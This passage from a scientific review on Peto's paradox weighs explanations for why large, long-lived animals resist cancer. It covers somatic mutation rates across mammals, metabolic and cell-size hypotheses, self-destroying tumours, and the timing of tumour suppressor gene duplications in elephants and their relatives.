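Athar and colleagues think that bats depend more on defences outside the cell, above all on immune surveillance, in which the immune system finds and destroys cells that are becoming cancerous. They compared gene activity in tissues from three bat species with gene activity in mice, rats and naked mole-rats. Genes typical of natural killer cells, immune cells that attack tumours and virus-infected cells, were more active in bat skin. Senescent bat cells also gave off weaker inflammatory signals than human or mouse cells,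 which could help because chronic inflammation promotes tumours.

Researchers who placed bat cells in mice for tumour experiments acknowledge that there is no direct evidence of immune surveillance against cancer in bats. Their experiments could not have found any, because the mice had weak immune systems and the cells were not exposed to a bat's immune system.

### Different answers to a long life

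The African spiny mouse is a clearer example of an animal that resists cancer better than its cells do. *African spiny mice show resistance to DMBA/TPA-induced squamous carcinogenesis* reports that its fibroblasts need only two hits, like those of a laboratory mouse, yet the living animals resisted skin carcinomas when researchers applied a carcinogen and then an irritant. Counting hits in cultured cells can therefore badly underestimate an animal's protection, so the bat results do not show that bats are poorly defended.

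Azpurua and Seluanov argue that long-lived animals with active telomerase evolved cells that are more sensitive to signals from their surroundings, such as crowding in the naked mole-rat and interferon in the blind mole-rat. The role of the immune system may also differ between species. *An evolutionary medicine and life history perspective on aging and disease* reports that naked mole-rats lack natural killer cells and have smaller thymuses than mice (the thymus is where some immune cells mature), so they are very unlikely to rely on the immune defence that Athar and colleagues propose for bats.

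Some of these defences may have evolved for reasons other than cancer. *Interplay between hypoxia and inflammation in cancer progression*, a 2026 review, attributes the resistance of both mole-rats to adaptations to burrows with little oxygen. This explanation and the suggestion about bats and viruses both resemble Peto's guess that cancer resistance accompanies some other evolved ability, although in these animals that ability is something other than growing large.

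Unrelated large mammals have evolved the same defence, switching off telomerase, but no shared defence has yet been found in small, long-lived species. The mechanisms reported in these species may differ partly because most of the studies come from one laboratory, which has looked for a special mechanism in one species after another with different tests. Few of the mechanisms have been checked in the other species. A slower build-up of mutations is the most plausible shared defence among long-lived animals, and the naked mole-rat's gut cells gain mutations more slowly than a mouse's.

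## Mutation rates and lifespan in the gut cells of 16 mammals

Cagan, Baez-Ortega and colleagues (2022) measured the naked mole-rat's mutation rate in *Somatic mutation rates scale with lifespan across mammals*, which compared healthy colon cells from 16 mammal species. The longer a species lives, the more slowly its cells gain mutations, while body size makes almost no difference. As a result, a mouse and a person end their lives with similar numbers of mutations per cell.

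### Why single crypts

When researchers sequence a piece of tissue containing thousands of distantly related cells, most somatic mutations appear in too few DNA fragments to distinguish from sequencing errors. To detect these mutations, they need a group of cells with a recent common ancestor, because all the cells carry that ancestor's mutations.

Stem cells at the bottom of a colon crypt compete for space, and eventually the descendants of one replace all the others. The crypt then carries the mutations that this lineage has accumulated during the animal's life. Most mutations in human crypts come from processes inside the cell that also operate in other tissues, not from outside causes.

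Cagan and colleagues cut out single crypts with a laser, sequenced the whole genome of each, and discarded any variant that also appeared in other tissue from the same animal. To check the method, they sequenced two sections of one mouse crypt separately. The sections shared 93.5% of their mutations. Among five different crypts from one mouse, no pair shared more than two mutations. The final data covered 208 crypts from 56 individuals, including human crypts that an earlier study had sequenced.

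In dogs, people, mice, rats and naked mole-rats, mutations increased steadily with age, starting from about zero. Cagan and colleagues could therefore estimate a yearly rate by dividing the number of mutations in a crypt by the animal's age. They left out the harbour porpoise because they did not know its age. For seven of the other 15 species they had only one or two animals, so some species' rates are rough.

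### Lifespan matters and body mass hardly does

Cagan and colleagues measured lifespan as the age by which 80% of the individuals that reach adulthood have died, using zoo records for most species. The table shows single-letter changes in DNA, and its last column is the yearly rate multiplied by lifespan.

| Species | Adult mass | Lifespan | Mutations per year | Mutations by end of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
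| Mouse | 20 g | 3.7 years | 796 | about 2,900 |
| Naked mole-rat | 35 g | 25 years | 93 | about 2,300 |
| Giraffe | 800 kg | 24 years | 99 | about 2,400 |
| Human | 62 kg | 84 years | 47 | about 3,900 |

Across the 15 species, lifespan varied 30-fold, the yearly mutation rate 17-fold and body mass almost 40,000-fold. The number of mutations at the end of life varied only threefold, from about 1,800 to 5,400.

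Heavier species had lower mutation rates, but they also tend to live longer. Once Cagan and colleagues accounted for lifespan, body mass explained only 6% of the remaining variation, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). When they accounted for body mass instead, lifespan explained 82%. The result held when they left out the naked mole-rat, used maximum lifespans or accounted for shared ancestry.

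Fifteen species are too few to rule out a small effect of size. But the effect would have to be large if slower mutation alone made up for the giraffe having 23,000 times as many cells as a naked mole-rat. If cancer requires six hits, the giraffe would need 5.3 times fewer mutations per cell by the end of its life (the sixth root of 23,000), and if it requires four, 12 times fewer, but the two species end life with about the same number.

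### What is left of the multistage formula

The multistage formula puts an animal's lifetime risk at about N(ut)^m. If hits arrive in proportion to mutations, their yearly rate u falls as one over the lifespan t, so ut is the same number, k, in every species. The risk becomes

Nk^m

The predicted cancer risk therefore no longer depends on lifespan, which fits the cancer records, in which Butler and colleagues found no significant effect of lifespan. But it still depends on N, the number of cell lines at risk, so a giraffe would get about 23,000 times as many cancers as a naked mole-rat if both needed the same number of hits. Ishikawa, Sugimoto and Sato (2026), in *From mice to humans*, therefore call the finding only a partial resolution of Peto's paradox, and Cagan and colleagues suggest that large animals evolved other defences. One possible defence is to require more hits. In Calabrese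 and Shibata's colon model, k is 2.4%, so each extra hit cuts the risk about 41-fold and three would be enough for the giraffe.

The cancellation is also only approximate. The formula raises lifetime mutations to the power m, the number of hits, so with six hits a threefold difference in mutations becomes a 650-fold difference in risk per cell line.

The measured yearly mutation rate is 17 times higher in mice than in people. This gap is much larger than the threefold difference that led Nunney to doubt that mutation rates could explain the paradox, but much smaller than the 95-fold reduction that the formula requires if cancer takes six hits. The remaining difference would be explained if human cells needed about three more hits to become cancerous.

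If the relation between mutation rate and lifespan extended to a lifespan of 200 years, a bowhead whale's gut cells would gain about 16 mutations a year, a third of the human rate. If a cell needs five hits to become cancerous, the whale's rate would have to be about a ninth of the human rate to match a person's cancer risk.

### Why long-lived animals mutate more slowly

Cagan and colleagues think natural selection shaped mutation rates by favoring better protection of DNA in long-lived species, probably through several repair systems. They sorted the mutations into three types by their patterns, which suggest different causes, including the spontaneous decay of one DNA letter and damage from oxygen. Longer-lived species gained fewer mutations of each type per year, and fewer small insertions and deletions. The total number of mutations followed lifespan more closely than any single type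 did, as it would if selection acted on the total.

It is less clear that this selection was against cancer. Selection against cancer should give large animals lower mutation rates than small ones with the same lifespan, because large animals have more cells to protect. Selection against other effects of ageing would not depend on cell number in the same way. However, Cremer, Abplanalp and Rieger (2022), in *Time's up*, point out that people with inherited defects in DNA repair can have far higher mutation rates without obvious premature ageing.

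The relation could also come partly from weaker selection in short-lived species. Beichman, Zhu and Harris (2024), in *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*, give the example of the turquoise killifish, which lives in African ponds that dry up every year. Since no adult survives the dry season, selection hardly acts on problems that appear later. Nearly 40% of the fish's genes, including several for DNA repair, show signs of weakened selection.

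Another possibility is that long-lived species evolved accurate repair to protect their eggs and sperm, and the rest of the body benefited. Beichman and colleagues explain why this is doubtful. Selection on inherited mutations should work best in species with large breeding populations, such as mice, and people do pass on two to four times as many new mutations per generation as mice. (Per year, the mouse's inherited rate is higher, because its generations are so short.)

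Differences in how often stem cells divide explain part of the relation between mutation rate and lifespan. Ishikawa and colleagues report that stem cells in the human colon divide about once a week, and that naked mole-rat stem cells also divide more slowly than those of mice. *Adult stem cell activity in naked mole rats for long-term tissue maintenance* (2023) gives rates of 181 divisions a year in mice and 50 in people. This difference accounts for about 3.6-fold of the 17-fold gap in mutation rate between mice and people. The remaining fivefold gap comes from the number of mutations per division, which is about 4.4 in mice, 2 in naked mole-rats and 1 in people.

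These figures count every mutation as if it happened during cell division, but some happen between divisions. According to *Somatic mutations and genome mosaicism in aging and disease* (2026), human neurons, which do not divide, gain about 17 mutations a year. Some of the difference "per division" must therefore come from DNA damage that builds up between divisions. Metabolism may also be a shared cause, but resting metabolic rate added no significant explanatory power once Cagan and colleagues had included lifespan (p = 0.083).

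### Blood and connective tissue

Jan Vijg, a geneticist who studies mutation and ageing, told Live Science in 2022 that the result would probably hold for most other body cells (*Ticking time bombs of DNA mutation may dictate when animals die*). It holds only weakly in blood. For *Clonal dynamics and somatic evolution of haematopoiesis in mouse*, Kapadia, Williams and colleagues (2025) grew colonies from single blood stem cells and early progenitor cells of laboratory mice and sequenced them. The cells gained about 45 mutations a year, only about three times the human rate of 14 to 17. At 30 months, a very old mouse had about 160 mutations per blood stem cell, while an old person has more than 1,500.

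Kapadia and colleagues checked whether they had missed mutations in the blood cells. Colon crypts from the same aged mice had many more mutations than the blood cells, as Cagan and colleagues had found, and a second sequencing method gave a similar count for blood. So in blood, differences in mutation rate do not cancel out differences in lifespan. If a blood cancer needed two hits, a tenfold difference in lifetime mutations would give each human cell lineage about 100 times the risk of a mouse lineage.

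Kapadia and colleagues also estimated that blood cells gain 1.80 mutations per cell division early in life in mice and 1.84 in people. Mouse blood cells therefore seem to copy DNA as accurately as human ones, and the researchers attribute the faster mutation rate in mice to more DNA damage, less repair or both.

Experiments on fibroblasts test repair more directly, because researchers can give every species the same damage. In *Maintenance of genome sequence integrity in long- and short-lived rodent species*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues treated cells from four rodents with a drug that breaks DNA, and the longer-lived species generally gained fewer mutations. In *Mutagen-induced somatic mutation rate in primary mammalian cells*, Heid, Sun and colleagues (2026) treated cells from ten mammals with ENU, the chemical that Firsanov's team had used on whale cells. The number of new mutations fell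 as lifespan increased, but lifespan explained only 21% of the variation and body weight 9%.

The rat did not fit the pattern, because it lives about as long as a mouse but its cells gained nearly as few mutations as human cells. Heid and colleagues considered whether the rat needs better repair because it is about ten times heavier than a mouse, but the weak link with body weight across all ten species gave that idea little support. ENU also causes only one kind of damage, so a species could repair that kind well and others badly.

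### Do species that mutate faster get more cancer?

In their survey of zoo animals, Compton and colleagues found that neoplasia and malignancy were more common in species with higher somatic mutation rates. The evidence is limited by the small number of species. In the preprint, they had mutation rates for only nine species and asked for more data, and AACR's *Why Elephants Don't Get Cancer but Ferrets Do* describes an analysis of 15 species.

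The formula does not clearly predict this link either. Cancer risk should depend on the mutations a cell line collects over a lifetime, and the species with the highest yearly rates have the shortest lives. A link with the yearly rate might only mean that short-lived species get more tumours in zoos, where they live much longer than in the wild. But AACR also lists greater longevity among the factors associated with more cancer, which suggests the opposite. Fifteen species are not enough to separate these effects.

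*Germline mutation rate predicts cancer mortality across 37 vertebrate species* (2024) reports a similar link for inherited mutations. Species that passed on more new mutations had higher cancer mortality, but the mutation rate explained only 13% of the variation.

### Mutated cells in healthy tissue

Many cells with cancer mutations never become cancerous, although all these comparisons treat mutations as steps towards cancer. *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale* (2025) describes how ageing human tissues fill with clones, groups of cells descended from one mutated cell, whose mutations help them outgrow their neighbours. Most of these clones stay microscopic. *Aging and Clonal Behavior of Hematopoietic Stem Cells* (2022) reports that 10–20% of people over 70 have such clones in their blood, often with mutations in TP53 or other cancer genes, but do not have blood cancer.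 Kapadia and colleagues found similar small clones in old mice.

The multistage model predicts that healthy tissue will contain many cells with one or two cancer mutations. In Calabrese and Shibata's model, nearly three million of the colon's stem cell lines carry any particular hit by age 90. About 70,000 carry two particular hits and 40 carry four, but only one person in 40 has a line with all six.

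The growth of clones is harder to reconcile with the model, because it should make cancer much more common than the formula implies unless something, such as the surrounding tissue or the immune system, stops most clones from progressing.

The colon data show little about how mutated clones spread, because crypt walls already confine them. Cagan and colleagues found no gene in any species in which mutations clearly helped cells to spread, though they had too few mutations for a sensitive test. By the end of life, a crypt has about 3,200 mutations on average, of which only about 31 change the protein-coding parts of genes, and few of those are likely to be hits. The mutation count is therefore a good measure of how fast DNA changes, but it measures how fast hits arrive only if a similar share of mutations are hits in every species.

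## Explanations from metabolism, cell turnover and competing tumours

Some researchers think that large animals need fewer evolved defences than the multistage formula implies, because being large itself offers some protection. Their cells use energy more slowly, which might reduce DNA damage, and may also divide less often. Both ideas fit Peto's guess that cancer resistance comes with the ability to grow large. A third proposal is that tumours in very large animals destroy themselves before they become big enough to kill the animal.

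### Slower metabolism

A large animal uses more energy than a small one, but less per gram. Savage, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Scaling of number, size, and metabolic rate of cells with body size*, compared 626 mammal species and found that energy use per gram falls roughly as body mass to the power of −1/4. A species 10,000 times heavier than another therefore uses about a tenth as much energy per gram. A mouse uses about seven times as much per gram as a person.

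When cells burn fuel, they also produce reactive oxygen species, unstable molecules that can damage DNA. According to the metabolic rate hypothesis, the cells of large animals produce fewer of these molecules and so acquire cancer-causing mutations more slowly.

Suppose cells acquire hits in proportion to their energy use. A 150-tonne blue whale weighs 7.5 million times as much as a 20 g mouse, so its cells would acquire hits about 52 times more slowly. If cancer needs six hits, the risk per cell line at any given age would fall by a factor of 52 to the sixth power, or about 20 billion. That is more than enough to offset the whale's greater number of cells. But the whale lives about 90 years and the mouse two, and a 45-fold longer life raises the risk about 8-billion-fold. Over its lifetime, the whale would still get about three million times as many cancers as the mouse.

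Across mammals, lifespan rises with body mass to the power of about 0.3, nearly as fast as energy use per gram falls. A slower metabolism would therefore make up for a large animal's longer life, but not for its extra cells.

### Why large dogs count against the metabolic explanation

*Resolving Peto's paradox* tested the hypothesis within species as well as between them. Larger people and larger dogs also use less energy per gram, so if energy use controls the mutation rate, they should be protected too. Nunney assumed that the rate of hits scales with body mass to the power of −0.3. For individuals with the same lifespan, cancer risk then scales with body mass to the power of 1 − 0.3m, where m is the number of hits cancer needs. Risk should rise with size if cancer needs two hits, stay almost level if it needs three, and fall if it needs four or more.

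If cancer takes four hits, the number that fits Nunney's dog records, the metabolic hypothesis predicts that a dog five times heavier than another has 28% less cancer at the same age. The heavier dog actually has about five times as much. Taller people also get more cancer, which counts against the hypothesis too. If mutation rate fell more steeply with size, the hypothesis would better explain the differences between species, but its predictions for dogs and people would be even worse.

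Maciak and Michalak (2014) had already argued in *Cell size and cancer* that comparisons within a species might mislead, because breeders have given dogs many health problems besides cancer, and because unusual height often goes with abnormal hormone levels that make cells divide faster. These effects could hide some benefit from a slow metabolism, but they would have to hide it to about the same extent in dogs and people, because cancer rises roughly as expected from cell number in both species.

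When used to compare species, Nunney's model led to the same conclusion as the whale example. Even with the full metabolic effect, a 1% lifetime risk in a mouse became 100% in a person and in a blue whale for all three cancers in the model. To bring the risk back to 1%, the mutation rate would have to fall a further 27- to 198-fold in the person and 20- to 1,070-fold in the whale.

The measured mutation rates also fit the hypothesis poorly. A giraffe weighs about 23,000 times as much as a naked mole-rat, so under the hypothesis its gut cells should gain mutations about 12 times more slowly, but the two rates are nearly the same. The naked mole-rat's metabolism is unusually slow for its size, which may explain part of the mismatch.

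### Fast metabolism and long life

Birds use energy faster than mammals of the same size, yet they usually live longer, and zoo surveys have found less cancer in them. Bats use energy very quickly in flight and also live unusually long, although many species save energy by hibernating or letting their bodies cool at rest. Nunney cites an analysis of mammals that found no link between metabolic rate and lifespan after allowing for body size. *What Animal Cancers teach us about Human Biology* describes the opposite mismatch in the Greenland shark, the longest-lived vertebrate known. Researchers found signs of high oxidative stress (damage from reactive oxygen species) in the shark, where the metabolic hypothesis would predict little.

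These animals show that a long life does not require a slow metabolism or low oxidative stress. A slower metabolism might still lower cancer risk, even in animals with strong defences.

Comparing animals of the same size tests the role of metabolism more directly. Maciak (2022), in *Cell size, body size and Peto’s paradox*, describes laboratory mice bred for high or low resting energy use but with the same body mass. The high-energy mice had more oxidative damage and, in unpublished data on 12 animals, developed more colorectal cancer. This suggests that metabolism can affect cancer risk, but the two lines also differ in their immune responses and in the size of their organs and cells. *A phylogenetic review of cancer resistance highlights evolutionary solutions to Peto’s Paradox* concludes that data on how metabolism directly contributes to cancer incidence are lacking.

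### Could a slow metabolism help the immune system?

van den Berg, Elphick and colleagues (2025), in *Immunometabolic Gatekeeping*, propose a different route from metabolism to cancer. Tissues that use energy quickly also produce waste such as lactate and acid. If the waste builds up faster than it can diffuse away, it weakens the immune cells that would otherwise destroy a tumour. Molecules diffuse at about the same speed in every species, so a large animal with a slow metabolism should have less of this waste around its cells.

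Van den Berg and colleagues draw their evidence mainly from people. Patients with many T cells (immune cells that can kill cancer cells) in a tumour usually do better, but this is not true of several cancers of the kidney, brain and eye, organs that use a lot of energy. The heart also uses a lot of energy and almost never gets cancer, which the researchers attribute partly to how it handles its waste. They similarly attribute the cancer resistance of bats and naked mole-rats to changes that reduce waste or energy use. The proposal is therefore hard to test without measurements of waste in the healthy tissues of many species, which they do not provide.

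Any such benefit would also have to be very large to resolve the paradox on its own. Nunney modelled an immune system that destroys only fully cancerous cells and one that can recognise a cell after a single hit. The second case is the most favourable, because the immune system gets another chance to destroy the cell at every hit. Even then, if a mouse's immune system caught no such cells, a person's would have to destroy about 99.95% of them and a blue whale's 99.9992%.

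Nunney doubts that evolution could achieve this, because cancer cells closely resemble healthy ones. An immune system that caught nearly all of them would probably attack healthy tissue too. Cancer drugs that release the immune system's natural brakes often have this side effect.

### Larger cells that divide less often

Maciak and Michalak argue that large animals have larger cells as well as more of them, and that large cells divide less often and use less energy. Even a small difference in division rate matters, because dividing 10% more often raises the risk of a cancer that needs six hits about 1.8-fold.

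They applied this to the model of a whale's colon with 1,000 times as many stem cells as a person's. They report that if the whale's stem cells divided half as often as a person's, its cancer risk would fall within the range seen in mice and people. The formula does not support this. Halving the division rate cuts the risk 64-fold, so whales would still get about 16 times as many colorectal cancers as people on average, and about a third of whales would get one. A division rate a quarter of a person's, which they also modelled, would be more than enough.

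Maciak and Michalak had no measurements of how often whale stem cells divide, so they inferred a slower rate from the size of red blood cells, which have an area of about 110 square micrometres in mice, 170 in people and 215 in whales. A whale's red blood cells are only about a quarter larger than a person's, which is weak evidence that its colon cells divide half as often.

Whether other cells grow with body size depends on the type of cell. Savage and colleagues compiled the sizes of 18 cell types in mammals from mice to elephants. Fourteen types, including liver cells, fibroblasts and red blood cells, changed little or not at all with body mass. Only two types of neuron and two types of fat cell were clearly larger in larger mammals, and mature neurons do not divide. *Body-Mass Scaling of Metabolic Rate* reports that, overall, mammalian cell size scales with body mass to the power of only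 0.03 to 0.05. At that rate, a blue whale's cells would be about twice the size of a mouse's, so larger cells would account for very little of the 7.5-million-fold difference in mass.

Maciak objects that Savage and colleagues had red blood cell data for only 74 species. In a larger set of 298 mammals and 393 birds, heavier species had significantly larger red blood cells. But the trend in mammals was shallow, with a scaling exponent of 0.019, or 0.062 after allowing for shared ancestry, and it differed greatly between groups. Mammalian red blood cells also have no nucleus and cannot divide, and their size is a poor guide to the size of other mammalian cells. Maciak acknowledges that the role of cell size in Peto's paradox still needs experimental tests.

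The best support comes from tissues where many cancers start. Czarnoleski, Labecka and colleagues (2018), in *Concerted evolution of body mass and cell size*, measured six cell types in six rodent species and five bird species related to chickens. Larger species had larger cells in the gut lining, skin, kidney, cartilage and blood, but smaller liver cells. With so few species, the result may not hold for mammals in general. *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates* notes that data on cell size are still scarce and that not all mammalian cell types change size together.

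Cells in large animals could also divide less often without being larger. Savage and colleagues expect quickly dividing cells to stay the same size in large animals but to use energy more slowly, which may lengthen the time between divisions in proportion to the 1/4 power of body mass. Human cells would then divide about seven times less often than mouse cells. The estimated difference for gut stem cells is about half as large. Slower division therefore plausibly explains part of the paradox, but the evidence that it depends on cell size is weak.

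### Tumours that destroy themselves

A tumour is a population of cells that compete with each other, and Nagy, Victor and Cropper (2007), in *Why don't all whales have cancer*, proposed that this competition protects large animals. A growing tumour needs a blood supply, so its cells release signals that make new vessels grow. The proposed process then runs as follows:

1. A mutation produces a "cheater" cell that puts less effort into these signals and more into dividing.
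2. The cheater's descendants use the vessels that other cells have paid for, and outgrow them.
3. As cheaters take over, the blood supply fails and part or all of the tumour dies.

Nagy and colleagues call the growth of cheaters a hypertumour because it is a tumour growing on a tumour. They argue that a small animal dies of the original tumour before a hypertumour has time to develop.

A large animal should survive longer with a tumour of a given weight because the tumour takes up less of its body. *What Animal Cancers teach us about Human Biology* gives about 1 kg as a typical lethal size in people, or 1.4% of a 70 kg body. In a 1,500 kg beluga whale, a 1 kg tumour is 0.07% of the body, and a tumour would have to weigh about 20 kg to reach 1.4%. In a conference abstract also titled *Why Don’t All Whales Have Cancer*, Nagy estimates that a lethal tumour in a blue whale probably weighs at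 least 2,500 pounds (about 1.1 tonnes) and takes at least twice as long to develop as one in a person.

The extra time a whale's tumour would need to become lethal is less certain than the extra weight. A single cell becomes a 1 kg tumour after about 40 doublings, and ten more would bring it to a tonne. At a steady doubling rate, the whale's tumour would therefore need only a quarter more time. It would need twice as long only if growth slowed greatly, as it may in a large tumour. Small tumours can also kill by spreading or by destroying a vital tissue.

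Nagy and colleagues predicted that cancer would be more common but less lethal in large animals, and that their tumours would contain more dead tissue and more blood vessels. At the time, nobody had systematically compared tumours across mammals. The zoo surveys loosely fit the first prediction, because malignancies become slightly more common with size in mammals while cancer deaths do not.

Hypertumours would mostly stop cancers that had already grown large, so vets should find these cancers, or their remains, after death. If every cell carried the same risk, almost every elephant would have several, but vets have found malignancies in few zoo elephants. Hypertumours therefore cannot be the main protection in elephants, though nobody has comparable records for the largest whales.

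Direct evidence of cheaters is also thin. The New York Times (2015) describes an experiment in which Archetti and colleagues took cells from mouse tumours, switched off their genes for a growth signal, and put them back to see whether these artificial cheaters would make the tumour collapse. Carlo Maley told the newspaper that scientists had yet to document cheating in real tumours, but added, "I'm sure it happens."

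Banks's *Cancer Cells Parasitize Other Ones to Survive* reports that some cancer cells lacking a DNA repair protein complex survive by entering neighbouring tumour cells and taking their contents. This shows that cancer cells can exploit each other, but not that doing so harms the tumour. The survivors may even be better able to spread.

### Combining these effects with evolved defences

A slower metabolism could still reduce how much evolved protection a large animal needs. Nunney thought the data on people and dogs might allow an effect at most half as strong as the full metabolic one. An effect of that size would also match an estimate that mice gain mutations three times as fast as people, although that difference could itself be an evolved defence. The table shows how many more hits than a mouse each species would need to keep its lifetime risk at 1%.

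| Cancer | Person: no metabolic effect | Person: half effect | Whale: no metabolic effect | Whale: half effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal | 11.4 | 5.5 | 17.4 | 5.3 |
| Liver | 3.5 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Oesophageal | 6.1 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 4.4 |

The half effect helps the whale most, because metabolism offsets differences in size much better than differences in lifespan. With the half effect, a whale needs about as many extra hits as a person, and two or three extra tumour suppressor genes would be enough for any of these cancers. But even the half effect is generous, because it predicts that a dog five times heavier than another has only 1.9 times the cancer risk, not five times.

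Nunney's model already represents a slow metabolism as a lower rate of cell division, so adding slower division to these figures as a separate benefit would count the same protection twice. Hypertumours act after a cancer has formed, so they could add to any other defence. They might help to explain why large animals rarely die of cancer, but they would not reduce the number of extra hits needed to explain why vets find so few tumours in these animals.

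## Whether defences evolved before, with or after large size

Even if a slow metabolism helps, elephants and whales need better defences against cancer than their small ancestors had. An existing defence could have permitted large size by keeping cancer from killing the animals that grew bigger. Alternatively, large size could have evolved first, so that more animals died young of cancer and natural selection then favoured better defences. A defence that permitted large size should often also occur in relatives that stayed small, whereas one that evolved in response should appear mainly in lineages that became larger, during the increase in size or soon after. Lineages usually grow in steps, so a response to one increase in size may have permitted the next.

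### How biologists date a duplicated gene

Two copies of a gene start out identical and then gain mutations separately. Biologists estimate when the gene was duplicated by counting the differences between the copies and dividing by the rate at which differences build up. They estimate that rate from species whose split they can already date.

If two copies of a gene differ at 30 positions, and such a pair gains one difference per million years on average, the best estimate of their age is 30 million years, but chance alone leaves a 95% range of about 20 to 43 million. The rate also varies between lineages, and a copy that has stopped working gains mutations faster because selection no longer removes the harmful ones. If one copy overwrites another, their differences disappear and an old duplication looks recent.

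Even an accurate date shows only when the gene copy arose, which may have been millions of years before it had any function.

### The order of events in elephants

Sulak and colleagues built a family tree of TP53 genes and retrogenes from 65 mammals. They let the mutation rate vary between branches and calibrated the tree with the dates of five splits between mammal groups. They dated the first TP53 retrogene to about 64 million years ago, with a 95% range of 62.3 to 66.2 million. The narrow range is misleading because the result mostly reproduces one of the calibration dates, the split between elephants, hyraxes and manatees, which they had set at 64.2 million years ago with a range of about 62.2 to 66.2 million.

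For about 25 million years no further copies became established. The number then rose quickly after about 40 million years ago (range 30.8 to 48.6 million).

From the DNA of extinct relatives, Sulak and colleagues also estimated that the Columbian and woolly mammoths each had about 14 retrogenes, but that the American mastodon, whose lineage split from that of elephants about 25 million years ago, had only three to eight. If that is right, at least 11 of the African elephant's 19 retrogenes arose after the split. In *Pervasive duplication of tumor suppressors in Afrotherians* (2021), Vazquez and Lynch estimate that the last common ancestor of elephants and mastodons already weighed about 4.1 tonnes, compared with 4.8 tonnes for a modern African elephant. Most of the copies would therefore have arisen too late to allow the evolution of the elephant's large size.

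The mastodon estimate is weak, however. Only three of about 519,000 DNA fragments matched a TP53 gene or retrogene. Sulak and colleagues reached their upper estimate of eight by using the estimated dates of the elephant's copies to decide which ones the mastodon should share, so the mastodon is not an independent check on those dates. Their search also missed retrogene 12 in the Asian elephant, although they found its RNA in that species' cells.

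Retrogene 12, the most active copy, matters most. Its promoter comes from a jumping gene. In elephant cells, the African elephant's version of this promoter tripled the activity of a test gene, while a reconstruction of the jumping gene's original sequence had no effect. The promoter must therefore have gained this ability after the jumping gene spread. African and Asian elephants both use retrogene 12, so it was probably working before their lineages split about 8 million years ago. It could have started working at any time between the beginning of the expansion and that split, so we can't tell whether it came before or after large size.

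### When LIF6 came back to life

The dates for LIF6, the revived gene that p53 switches on, are even less clear. An early preprint of Vazquez's study put the origin of the gene's p53 switch at about 31 million years ago. The published abstract gives no date and places the switch's origin only in the period when the elephant lineage was becoming large.

News reports on the published paper disagree about when LIF6 was reactivated. Science News dated this to about 59 million years ago, but Genetic Literacy Project's *Zombie gene could explain why elephants rarely get cancer* (2018) reports that the gene first appeared then as a useless copy and was reactivated later. The later date seems more likely because it fits the preprint's date for the switch. Quanta Magazine's *A Zombie Gene Protects Elephants From Cancer* (2017) reports that only living and extinct elephants have LIF6.

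UChicago Medicine dates the switch to 25 to 30 million years ago, about when the groundhog-sized ancestors of elephants began to grow. This fits poorly with the body sizes that Vazquez and Lynch later reconstructed, in which the ancestor of the whole elephant lineage already weighed about 410 kg. By their estimates, a switch that evolved 31 million years ago would have appeared while the lineage was growing from 0.4 to 4 tonnes. But the date for the TP53 expansion has a range of 18 million years, and a similar error in the switch's date could place it after the growth.

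### Extra tumour suppressor genes in smaller relatives

Elephants belong to Afrotheria, a group of mammals that also includes sea cows, hyraxes, aardvarks, tenrecs and golden moles. Most are small, but very large species also evolved separately among the hyraxes and sea cows. The extinct *Titanohyrax* weighed about 1.3 tonnes and Steller's sea cow 8 to 10 tonnes.

Vazquez and Lynch searched the genomes of these animals for extra copies of about 18,000 human genes and worked out which branch of the family tree each duplication happened on. They then identified the pathways (sets of genes that work together) that were unusually common among the duplicated genes and counted how many were related to cancer. They expected duplications in cancer-related pathways mainly in lineages that had evolved large bodies.

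| Lineage | Body mass | Pathways related to cancer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor of elephants, sea cows, hyraxes and aardvarks | 17 kg | 0% | 15% |
| Ancestor of elephants, sea cows and hyraxes | 25 kg | 18% | 13% |
| Ancestor of elephants and sea cows | 297 kg | 63% | 19% |
| Ancestor of all elephants and their extinct kin | 413 kg | 39% | 10% |
| Aardvark | 60 kg | 38% | 15% |
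| Ancestor of tenrecs and golden moles | living species up to about 120 g | 37% | 15% |
| Lesser hedgehog tenrec | up to about 120 g | 22% | 15% |
| Rock hyrax | 3 kg | 3% | 15% |

Duplications of cancer-related genes are also common in elephants' small and medium-sized relatives. Vazquez and Lynch suggest that these extra genes made it easier for hyraxes, sea cows and elephants to evolve large bodies independently. If so, some defences evolved before large size and permitted it.

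The evidence is weakest in the smallest animals, because some of their genomes are poorly assembled. A gene broken into pieces in the assembly can look like several copies. In the genomes of the smaller relatives and of sloths and armadillos, 13–24% of genes appeared to be duplicated, compared with 3–8% in elephants, sea cows, hyraxes and aardvarks. Vazquez and Lynch corrected for broken genes but still judged the golden mole's genome too poor for the pathway comparison. The result for the ancestor of tenrecs and golden moles depends partly on that genome. The aardvark is in the group with fewer apparent duplications, but at 60 kg it is not a small animal.

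A duplicated gene may not work. In the manatee, some of the extra copies of TP53, LIF and several other genes contain early stop signals, so they probably make no normal protein. Two earlier comparisons of mammals found no link between body size and the number of tumour suppressor genes, although one found more copies in long-lived species.

Duplications also do not explain the step that needed the most protection. The ancestors of elephants and aardvarks grew from about 0.3 kg to 17 kg and came to live longer. According to the multistage formula, they needed a cut in cancer risk of about 10,000-fold to keep cancer equally common. Vazquez and Lynch found only nine duplicated genes on that branch and no excess of cancer pathways among them. Nine genes are too few for a sensitive test, but other kinds of defence may have mattered more at that stage.

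The elephant lineage has gene duplications that its relatives lack, in 12 pathways including DNA repair, control of cell division and telomere maintenance. These look more like a response to size. Vazquez and Lynch also found that two genes that help control TP53, *STK11* and *GTF2F1*, were duplicated before TP53 itself, which may have made extra copies of TP53 less harmful. But this order depends on the first TP53 retrogene having arisen after hyraxes split off, and Sulak and colleagues found the retrogene in hyraxes and placed its origin before the split.

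*Parallel evolution of reduced cancer risk and tumor suppressor duplications in Xenarthra* describes a similar pattern in sloths, armadillos and anteaters. Tumour suppressor genes duplicated in bursts in the common ancestor of the whole group and in that of sloths and anteaters, and several later lineages became large. Cancer is extremely rare in the living species and nearly absent in armadillos. In both studies, however, the "reduced cancer risk" of extinct ancestors is calculated from their estimated size and lifespan, assuming that they got no more cancer than small animals do.

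### Species whose ancestors changed size quickly

Butler and colleagues looked for a link between the evolution of body size and cancer defences without examining particular genes. They used family trees of birds and mammals in which branches are longer where body size changed more than expected for the time elapsed. They then added up the branch lengths from the root of the tree to each living species to get a total for its whole history.

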